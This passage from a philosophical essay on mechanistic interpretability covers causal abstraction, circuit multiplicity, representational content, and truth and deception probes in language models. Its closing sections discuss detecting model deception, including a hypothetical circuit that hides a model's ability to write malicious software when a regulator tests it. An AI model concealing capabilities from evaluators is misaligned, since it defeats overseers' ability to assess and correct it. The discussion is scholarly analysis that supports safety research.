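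Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings, which worked even on networks that could not do the task, a case the theorem does not cover. On hierarchical equality, a small network with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. In another task, a language model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Pythia models with random weights reached 100 per cent at every size tested, although only trained models with at least 160 million parameters could do the task.

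One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear mapping became accurate only as the model learned the task, while the most complex mapping was nearly perfect from the start. But this remedy assumes that features are directions, and linear mappings can mislead too. Suppose that one neuron holds x = a + b + c and the network simply outputs x. A second neuron holds y = a + b − c, and nothing uses it. Half of x + y is a + b, and half of x − y is c, so a researcher can treat these two directions as the variables s and c:

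base (1, 2, 3): x = 6, y = 0, so s = 3 and c = 3
source (4, 5, 6): x = 15, y = 3, so s = 9 and c = 6
s from the source, c from the base: x = 9 + 3 = 12, y = 9 − 3 = 6.

The network outputs 12, and it would pass the test for every other pair too, although it adds all three numbers in one step. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear mappings can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable in a researcher's hypothesis. In one of its examples, the gender of a subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. The paper adds that the feature the researcher was looking for may still exist in a non-linear form. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all the corresponding interventions, this does not establish where in the network each variable is.

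A better remedy is to try the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested theirs on people's names that it had not been trained on, accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard rely mainly on tests like this. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm the theorem covers, since the mapping would give us real control over the network. But they deny that all such claims are explanatory. If a child solves hierarchical equality by comparing shapes and comparing faces, we would expect the child to manage with arrows that point up or down, and we would expect the same of a network that uses this algorithm. If the mapping has to be rebuilt for the arrows, the computation was probably happening in the mapping.

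This seems the right response to the theorem, but it weakens the argument about content. If a network has states for every causal role, its causal roles can't determine what its states are about. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that causal role is not enough when we want to explain how a system will behave in new situations, and they think we nearly always want to explain that.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

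Even with simple mappings, several descriptions can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every circuit. They found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly after everything else was removed. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a system of logic gates.

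Even a single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron outputs the sum of its two inputs, which is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). The neuron computes OR if the mapping counts every output above 0.5 as a 1, and AND if it counts only outputs above 1.5. The choice has to fit the neurons before and after it, but many combinations remain possible.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where the algorithms' intermediate variables might be. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

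The 85 circuits are less worrying than they seem. Removing the rest of a network shows what a part can do alone, and a network with spare capacity will contain many parts that can do the job. Several may contribute at once, and then it is a mistake to single one out as *the* circuit. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because each passes the causal test that researchers rely on. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer interpretations. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

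Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But a researcher who claims to have discovered what a neuron computes needs a reason to say it computes OR rather than AND. The simplicity of a circuit won't always provide that reason, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out.

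### Clocks and pizzas

Circuits that look different may have more in common when we describe them in less detail. Researchers have studied this with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 5 + 9 gives 2. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the first studies seemed to find two separate methods. In both, the network places each number on a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270.

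To add 5 and 9 on a 12-hour clock face, a "clock" network adds their angles, 150 and 270 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. A "pizza" network takes the midpoint between the two positions, which lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle also gives 420 degrees.

The two methods have different intermediate states. A clock network reaches the same state, 240 degrees, for 5 + 3 and 4 + 4, which both make 8. In a pizza network, the midpoint of 5 and 3 lies inside the circle, at 87 per cent of its radius, while the midpoint of 4 and 4 lies on the circle. Training settings affected which method a network learned, and some networks learned both.

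McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods are versions of one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and the answer is the only number in both sets.

The networks do something similar but less exact. They arrange the numbers around several circles, in a different order on each. A neuron is active when the answer lies within a stretch of one circle. Since each circle puts different numbers next to the correct answer, only the correct answer scores well on all of them. The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (12 on a clock), and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks,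 pizza networks and others. Their proofs assume that each neuron's response follows a simple wave, which their experiments support.

Both accounts of these networks can be true. Clocks and pizzas are different algorithms if the variables are angles and midpoints, but the same algorithm if the variables are only sets of possible answers. A more abstract algorithm fits more networks but describes each one in less detail. Anyone who claims that two models use the same algorithm should therefore specify that algorithm's intermediate variables.

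### Whether a computation needs content

The researchers in these studies never had to decide what the numbers represented. But Fodor held that there is "no computation without representation", a slogan that Geiger, Harding and Icard trace to his 1975 work.

The case for the slogan is that machines compute functions of things like numbers. A row of five 1s on a Turing machine's tape is not a number, so it has to stand for 5 before we can say the machine is adding 5 to something. In the network that adds three numbers, suppose that an activation of 1 stands for 2, 2 stands for 4, 3 stands for 8, and so on, doubling each time. Then the input (1, 2, 3) stands for 2, 4 and 8, and the output 6 stands for 64, which is 2 × 4 × 8. The network now multiplies, much as a slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths. In the interchange intervention it still outputs 12, which now stands for 4,096,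 and the algorithm for multiplication predicts the same result, because 512 × 8 = 4,096. Whether the network adds or multiplies seems to depend on what its states stand for.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini disagrees. On his *mechanistic account*, a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to transform states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states. The states need not stand for anything. The network therefore performs a single computation, which we can interpret as addition or as multiplication. The rock does not compute, because it has no such function.

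In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) mainly argues that brains do not process a language-like code as digital computers do, and he takes it as established that brains contain representations. But his definitions leave room for computation without content. He defines a digit, without mentioning meaning, as a discrete state of one of finitely many types that the system can reliably distinguish. He notes that the letters from which a digital system builds its words carry no semantic information by themselves. He also says that computations *can* manipulate representations in accordance with their content, which does not imply that they must. The continuous output of the French neuron is not a digit in this sense, but Piccinini also recognizes non-digital kinds of computation.

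Like Pylyshyn, Piccinini holds that every algorithm needs an architecture that can carry out its operations. This is another reason to reject a mapping that does the adding itself, and it doesn't depend on what any state means.

Interventions can't settle the dispute between Fodor and Piccinini, because their results are the same whether the circuit is described as adding or multiplying. Fodor has a point about the usual wording, since a researcher who claims that a circuit adds rather than multiplies is treating its states as standing for particular numbers. But a state can stand for the number 9 without standing for a price or a distance. A network can also make a computational mistake without misrepresenting anything in the world. If its partial sum for 7 and 8 is 14, Piccinini can say that it has failed to follow the rule it is supposed to follow, whether or not 14 stands for anything.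 In a shop's network, the same mistake also misstates the cost of a customer's books, but only because the shop uses 7 and 8 as prices.

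## Whether feature and circuit claims commit their authors to intentional content

Most interpretability researchers could run the same experiments and report the same results whatever they thought about content. But their explanations can still commit them to claims about content that they never state, just as a doctor who explains a fever by an infection is committed to the existence of microbes. If explanations that cite features work only when a state like v is about French, anyone who accepts those explanations has to accept that v is about French.

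### What content adds to a causal story

Williams and colleagues hold that feature explanations are representational explanations, and they think that content makes sense of the causal interactions between vehicles. A purely causal account of the French example lists separate facts about numbers, such as what raises the value along v and how a high value affects the scores of French words. If we add that the state in between is about French, we can see why these inputs lead to those outputs and why the arrangement helps the network predict text.

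A sceptic can reply that correlation explains the network's good predictions just as well, without v having to be about anything. The value along v is usually high in French text, and French words tend to follow one another, so the network predicts well.

The philosopher Alex Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, takes a possible answer from Dretske. When a soprano sings a word that means "love" and a glass shatters, the meaning plays no part in breaking the glass, because the same note would have broken it whatever the word meant. The content of an internal state might likewise have no effect on what the state causes. But Dretske distinguished the *triggering cause* of an event from its *structuring cause*. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and completes a circuit that turns on the boiler. The cold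 is the triggering cause. The structuring cause explains why the bending turns on a boiler at all, which is that an engineer wired it that way because the strip bends in the cold.

In a language model, training sets up the circuit, as the engineer did in the earlier case. On a given input, the later neuron raises the scores of French words because the value along v is high. It came to have this effect because, during training, that value was usually high when French words came next. If a state's content is what it indicated while the network was learning to rely on it, then v's content helps explain why the circuit exists.

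This seems the best case for saying that feature claims involve content, but it applies only to researchers who want to explain why a circuit is there, and many only describe how it runs. We can also describe the history in terms of activations, words and loss, as in the calculation of how the connection k grows. A follower of Dretske will say that this history gives v its content. If so, researchers are committed to content, but that commitment adds little to what they already believed.

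Grzankowski also shows how much the word "represents" can cover by discussing two networks that researchers describe in the same vocabulary. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then gives some milk to someone, the language model GPT-2 Small fills in "Mary" as the recipient. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit that does this by detecting the name that occurs twice, suppressing it and copying the other one. Grzankowski thinks this is closer to mechanical pattern matching than to understanding the sentence, which might involve using the information that people don't usually give things to themselves. He leaves open whether the circuit's states are about repeated words. He is more impressed by the other network, Othello-GPT. If its states affect its moves because they represent the board, he would count that as a real spark of intelligence.

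### The no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a stronger commitment in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posit to explain what they observe, and state that representations are about something. To defend this, they adapt Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism. Engineers rely on the theory of relativity to make satellite navigation accurate. It would be a miracle if the theory worked this well and were far from the truth, so it is probably roughly true, and the things it refers to probably exist.

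Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice. They first treat a trained network as a kind of theory, because it makes accurate predictions about data it has never seen. They argue that this success would be a miracle unless the network's representations roughly corresponded to things in the training data, and so in the world. They then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations pass Harding's tests for representation, they argue that this would be a miracle unless the explanation roughly matched what the network does. They conclude that we should be realists about features "as variables of computation".

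Variables of computation belong to the symbolic level, and Chomsky could accept them as representations that need not be of anything. The argument's first use has to support the claim that features are about the world, but it establishes only a correspondence. Tree rings correspond to a tree's age but cannot misrepresent it, and v could help predict French text by corresponding to accents.

The history of physics also gives reason for caution. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel developed a theory of light as waves in a medium called the ether. The theory's surprising prediction of a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow proved correct. Physicists still use much of Fresnel's mathematics but no longer believe in the ether. Some realists respond that a theory's success is stronger evidence for the structure it describes than for its account of what has that structure.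 On this view, a successful circuit description gives us reason to believe in the circuit's causal structure, but the labels in the description could still be wrong, as Fresnel was about the ether.

The argument's second use depends on how often wrong explanations pass the tests. Suppose that correct explanations pass 95 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 5 per cent, and that researchers test 10,000 explanations, of which 100 are correct. Then 95 correct explanations and 495 incorrect ones pass, so only 16 per cent of those that pass are correct. Overlooking how few of the tested explanations were correct is the base rate fallacy, an error in some earlier versions of the no-miracles argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a version by the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids this error by taking into account how often theories in a field succeed. If half of the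 10,000 explanations had passed, about half of the 10,000 must have been correct, and about 95 per cent of those that passed would be correct.

Both calculations assume that incorrect explanations rarely pass. But in the XOR experiments by Méloux and colleagues, mappings for two different algorithms passed the causal test perfectly. This result challenges Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that each network has a single ideal explanation. They can reply that they require a match at every layer, which many published circuits don't achieve.

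Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability raises a further difficulty because it excludes explanations by purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood. If content depends on function, as teleosemantics holds, then explaining a bad prediction by saying that v was wrong about the Spanish sentence is partly an explanation by purpose. They could answer that the states in a mechanism have content but that every step between them is causal. This is consistent, but it gives content no role in the mechanism.

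### Egan's gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that content is not part of the mechanism. Egan (2020), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, describes an adding machine. We map its physical states onto numbers, and being in the states for 2 and 3 causes the machine to go into the state for 5. To explain a cognitive ability, a theory also needs facts about the environment that show why computing a certain function is enough for success there. In the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan stresses that such a theory describes the internal structures without mentioning what they are about. Scientists may say that a structure represents an edge, but Egan regards this as a *gloss* on the causal account, and scientists can justify the gloss partly by how well it serves their purposes.

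For the French example, Egan's theory would include the function ReLU(v · h − 1), the later neuron's effect on the scores of French words, and the fact that values above 1 mostly occur just before French words. Together these explain why the network predicts French well and why it fails on the accented Spanish sentence, where the value is 1.8 but no French words follow. "The network represents the text as French" is a shorter way to put this, and it relates the mechanism to the ability we were asking about.

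Representations remain real even if their content is a gloss. Egan argues in her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, that talk of mental representations picks out real causes of behaviour, and that content has a role in explanation, though not the one realists give it. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents the view as an alternative both to realism and to treating representations as fictions. An interpretability researcher could adopt it by holding that v is real and has effects while treating the label "French text" as a convenience.

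Johan Heemskerk, in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, defends a larger role for content. On his reading of Egan, the gloss is a way for scientists to market their research, and only pragmatic principles govern it. This would be a strange account of how researchers label features, because someone who labelled v "legal contracts" would be wrong even if the label helped to attract funding. Egan could reply that a gloss has to fit the facts in the theory, and that "legal contracts" doesn't fit the facts about when v is active. Those facts fit both "this text is French" and "French words are coming", so it seems reasonable for researchers to pick whichever of the two suits their question.

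In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies call the two halves of Egan's position "uneasy bedfellows". In interpretability, the combination is uneasy because researchers often use content to find vehicles. They train a probe on texts sorted into French and other languages, or keep the dictionary entries they can label. If labels depend on researchers' interests, the list of vehicles seems to depend on them too. But an interest can lead researchers to a state without determining what the state does. Someone who had never seen the label could still check whether lowering the value along v makes French words less likely.

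### The intentional stance

Dennett explained content as part of a useful way of treating a whole system. Someone who wants to predict a chess computer's next move could study the physics of its chips or the design of its program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out what it ought to do. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. On his view, if taking this stance lets us reliably predict what a system will do, then the system has beliefs and goals, and we don't need to find anything inside it that matches each of them.

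Like Newell's knowledge level, the stance applies to a whole agent. A language model may know that it is reading French if assuming so predicts its behavior, whether or not anyone finds a French feature. A researcher who finds v has found part of the mechanism that makes this assumption predictive, but is not committed to the claim that v is about anything.

The standard objection is that the stance would also work for systems that plainly don't think. Grzankowski retells Ned Block's example of a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation up to a certain length. It would talk as well as a person, but only by looking up the next line. A defender of Dennett can answer that nobody could build it. If there were only ten sensible replies at each of forty turns, the machine would have to store 10⁴⁰ conversations, so any real system that talks so well must do something cleverer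 than looking up replies. This is a good answer about machines that could exist, but a defender who gives it concedes that what happens inside a system matters, at least as evidence.

Clever Hans was a real horse that seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped his hoof fourteen times when someone asked for 7 × 2, so for a while people could predict his behavior by assuming that he could multiply. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been responding to people's unconscious cues. Investigators discovered this by varying the conditions, without examining his brain. Researchers can also look inside a language model, and may be able to see in advance when the stance will fail, as it would for the model that seems to prefer formality but only copies the user's "vous".

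### Four uses of a label

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a network depends on what people want to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model can accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's view that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Williams and colleagues similarly think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it serves their aims.

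Perhaps the commitment to content depends on the research aim too. Of course, v doesn't come to be about French because a researcher needs it to be. But what a researcher has to assume about v does vary with the purpose of the label:

| Use of the label "French text" | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when v is active | The value will be high on a page of Flaubert | v is usually active on French text |
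| Predicting the effect of an intervention | Lowering the value will make French words less likely | v has this effect |
| Explaining success and failure by truth and error | The network predicted badly because it took Spanish for French | v can be right or wrong about the text |
| Predicting behaviour in new settings | The value will be high on French written without accents | v's responses extend to the new cases |

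The first use doesn't require content, and can favour a label that would be useless as a statement of content. In the earlier example, "French text or accented Spanish" matched the activity of v better than "French text" did. A researcher who scores labels by how well they predict activity should therefore prefer the longer label, although it makes v's response to accented Spanish correct by definition.

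Researchers can also predict the effects of intervening on v without attributing intentional content to it. The most useful label for this purpose would describe what v does, such as "raises the scores of French words". A feature can respond to one thing and promote another, so researchers sometimes need two labels, but neither has to state what the feature is about.

Content is hard to avoid in the third use. We can explain the bad prediction by saying that the value along v was 1.8 and that no French words followed. But this leaves out that the network makes the same mistake with the Spanish sentence as with an English menu full of French dishes. In both cases, it treats text as French when it isn't. To group these cases as errors, we need a standard that v can fail to meet. Egan would say that the standard comes from our interest in French, and a teleosemanticist would say that it comes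 from v's history. A researcher who explains failures this way can leave that dispute open, but can't claim to be describing only a pattern of activity.

Predictions about new settings are a borderline case. Suppose v stays high on French without accents, on the misspelled French of text messages and on French written in Morse code. These texts have little in common except that they are French, much as Pylyshyn's differently worded posters had only their meaning in common. A researcher would have a good reason to say that the network represents French and to use this to predict further cases. Strictly, the prediction requires only that the regularity continue, not that v be capable of error. But without a hypothesis about what v represents, the researcher would have little idea which new cases it would cover.

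Grzankowski gives a case where the difference matters morally. A bank tests two models for deciding on mortgages, and neither approves any Hispanic American applicants. One model responds to a strange, financially irrelevant property that happens to match ethnicity perfectly. The other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. Grzankowski thinks the bank should shut both down, but that only the second implements racism. The applicants suffer the same harm either way, so a bank could reasonably look at outcomes first. But we can't explain what is wrong with the second model in particular without saying what its states are about.

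### From features to propositions and beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that interpretability researchers should aim to explain AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He proposes the goal of "thought logging", or recording a system's relevant attitudes over time. As Williams and colleagues report, Chalmers points out that general talk of "features" hides differences between kinds of content. A state may represent an object such as Paris, a relation such as being the capital of something, or the proposition that Paris is the capital of France.

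Only a proposition can be true or false by itself. When we said that v might be wrong about a sentence, we were already treating its high value as meaning "this text is French", not just as representing the property of being French. Even a state with that content need not be a belief. Believing that a house is on fire and intending to set it on fire both involve the proposition that the house is on fire, but they differ in what the system does with it. A researcher who finds a direction for "the house is on fire" therefore still has to find out whether it leads the system to report a fire or to start one.

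This may be why Ayonrinde and Jaburi place propositional interpretability outside mechanistic interpretability, though they allow that it could be useful. A log of a model's beliefs would not show step by step how the model produced its answer.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that some of these attributions are reasonable even without such a log. They think that if something converses coherently and seems to know things, we should treat it as having a mind until we find a reason not to. They apply this to states we can understand in metaphysically undemanding terms, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires, and advise more caution about consciousness.

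One way to challenge such attributions is to show that a model's successes don't generalize. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but can only guess on everyone else's, we suspect memorization. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but warn that failures can have other causes. Many models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. In that case, the mistake doesn't show that the model can't count.

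Another challenge is that the models learned from text by people who have beliefs, so we would expect them to sound as if they had beliefs whether or not they do. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people who argue this way tend to assume that such training can't produce beliefs, which is the point in dispute. That reply seems fair against anyone who claims to have proved that models have no beliefs. It does less to support the default, because if we would expect the same conversation either way, the conversation is weak evidence of belief. In any case, Grzankowski and colleagues make their claim about whole chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, so someone could accept it and still deny that any single direction in a network is about anything.

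### Looking for beliefs with truth probes

Researchers have tried to locate a model's beliefs directly, partly to detect lies. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They described their aim as extracting the model's "internal belief", and called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

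In the same year, Collin Burns and colleagues published a method that doesn't require anyone to label statements as true or false. The researcher pairs each statement with its negation, and the probe assigns a probability p to the statement and q to the negation. Training then minimizes

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should. The second penalizes giving both statements a probability near 0.5. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the total is 0 + 0.01, whereas if both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25. So the probe learns to give one statement in each pair a high probability and the other a low one.

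Truth satisfies this condition, but so do other properties. "Most people would agree with this" also tends to hold of a statement or its negation but not both. The total is the same if p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, so the method alone can't distinguish truth from falsehood.

The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in a 2024 paper and found that they did not generalize reliably. For example, classifiers that had learned from ordinary statements did badly on negated ones. A classifier that had learned which words belong together would fail in this way, accepting both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that a state is a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that suits its content.

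Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded to both points in 2024. They built new sets of statements to test generalization, and intervened on the activations to check that the directions they found affected the model's output. Their work improved the evidence that models have and use states that track the truth of simple statements. But a model that answers quiz questions might use the same state for "this is true" and "this is the answer people expect", and testing it on statements everyone agrees on can't separate the two.

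### Four conditions for belief-like states

In a paper published in 2025, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for counting a state in a language model as belief-like:

- Accuracy: the state should usually be right about matters that we would expect the model to know.
- Coherence: the model's states should fit together, so that a model which strongly accepts a statement does not also accept its negation.
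- Uniformity: the model should represent truth in the same way across subjects, and not have one direction for geography and an unrelated one for arithmetic.
- Use: the state should guide what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein think that a state can meet these conditions to varying degrees, and that the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. Calling a state a belief is then less of an all-or-nothing commitment, but it still commits us to the state having content, because we can't score a state for accuracy until we know which proposition it is supposed to be about.

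A belief requires more than the French direction v provides. Even if v is about French and the network uses it, v has only one subject. A high value might be accurate, but it has few other states to cohere with, and v can't represent truth uniformly across geography and arithmetic. Someone can therefore claim that v has intentional content without claiming that the model believes anything. Claiming that the model *believes* the text is French also requires showing how v works together with what the model represents about other things.

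### Lying and deception

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and lying as asserting something that one does not believe. Williams and colleagues use these definitions to show that a truth probe does not establish either one just by detecting a mismatch between a model's internal state and its output. The model could be telling a joke or writing a story in which Lyon is the capital of France. A researcher who calls the mismatch a lie has to claim that the model asserted something it did not believe, and one who calls it deception also has to attribute an intention.

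We could weaken the definition of deception and call a model deceptive if it regularly gives answers that people predictably misunderstand. This definition makes no claim about beliefs or intentions. But as Williams and colleagues note, it no longer matches the original hope that interpretability would find something in the model's internal states that distinguishes deception from misleading behaviour in general.

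More recent probes are designed to detect deception itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes partly on examples in which they had instructed a model to be honest or dishonest. They found the results promising but not yet good enough for a reliable defence. A probe trained this way may respond to an instruction to deceive, or to the model's playing a dishonest character. It could still be a useful alarm, because an alarm only needs to go off in the right cases. But the alarm alone would not justify a company's claim that its model *intended* to mislead an evaluator.

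Williams and colleagues also describe three imaginary circuits. The first makes a model hide its ability to write malicious software when it detects that a regulator is testing it. The second makes the model withhold the home addresses of public figures. The third makes it withhold a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tell them to seek emergency care. In all three cases the model withholds information it has, so a researcher could easily label each circuit a "deception circuit", but only the first clearly looks like one that developers should remove.

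To show that the first circuit deceives in the full sense, a researcher would need evidence that it hides the ability *in order to* keep the regulator from knowing about it. Pylyshyn's test for cognitive penetrability suggests telling the model, convincingly and in several different ways, that the regulator already knows about the ability. If the model was hiding it to keep the regulator from knowing, it would no longer have that reason to do so. If the circuit only reacts to signs of an inspection, it would go on hiding the ability.
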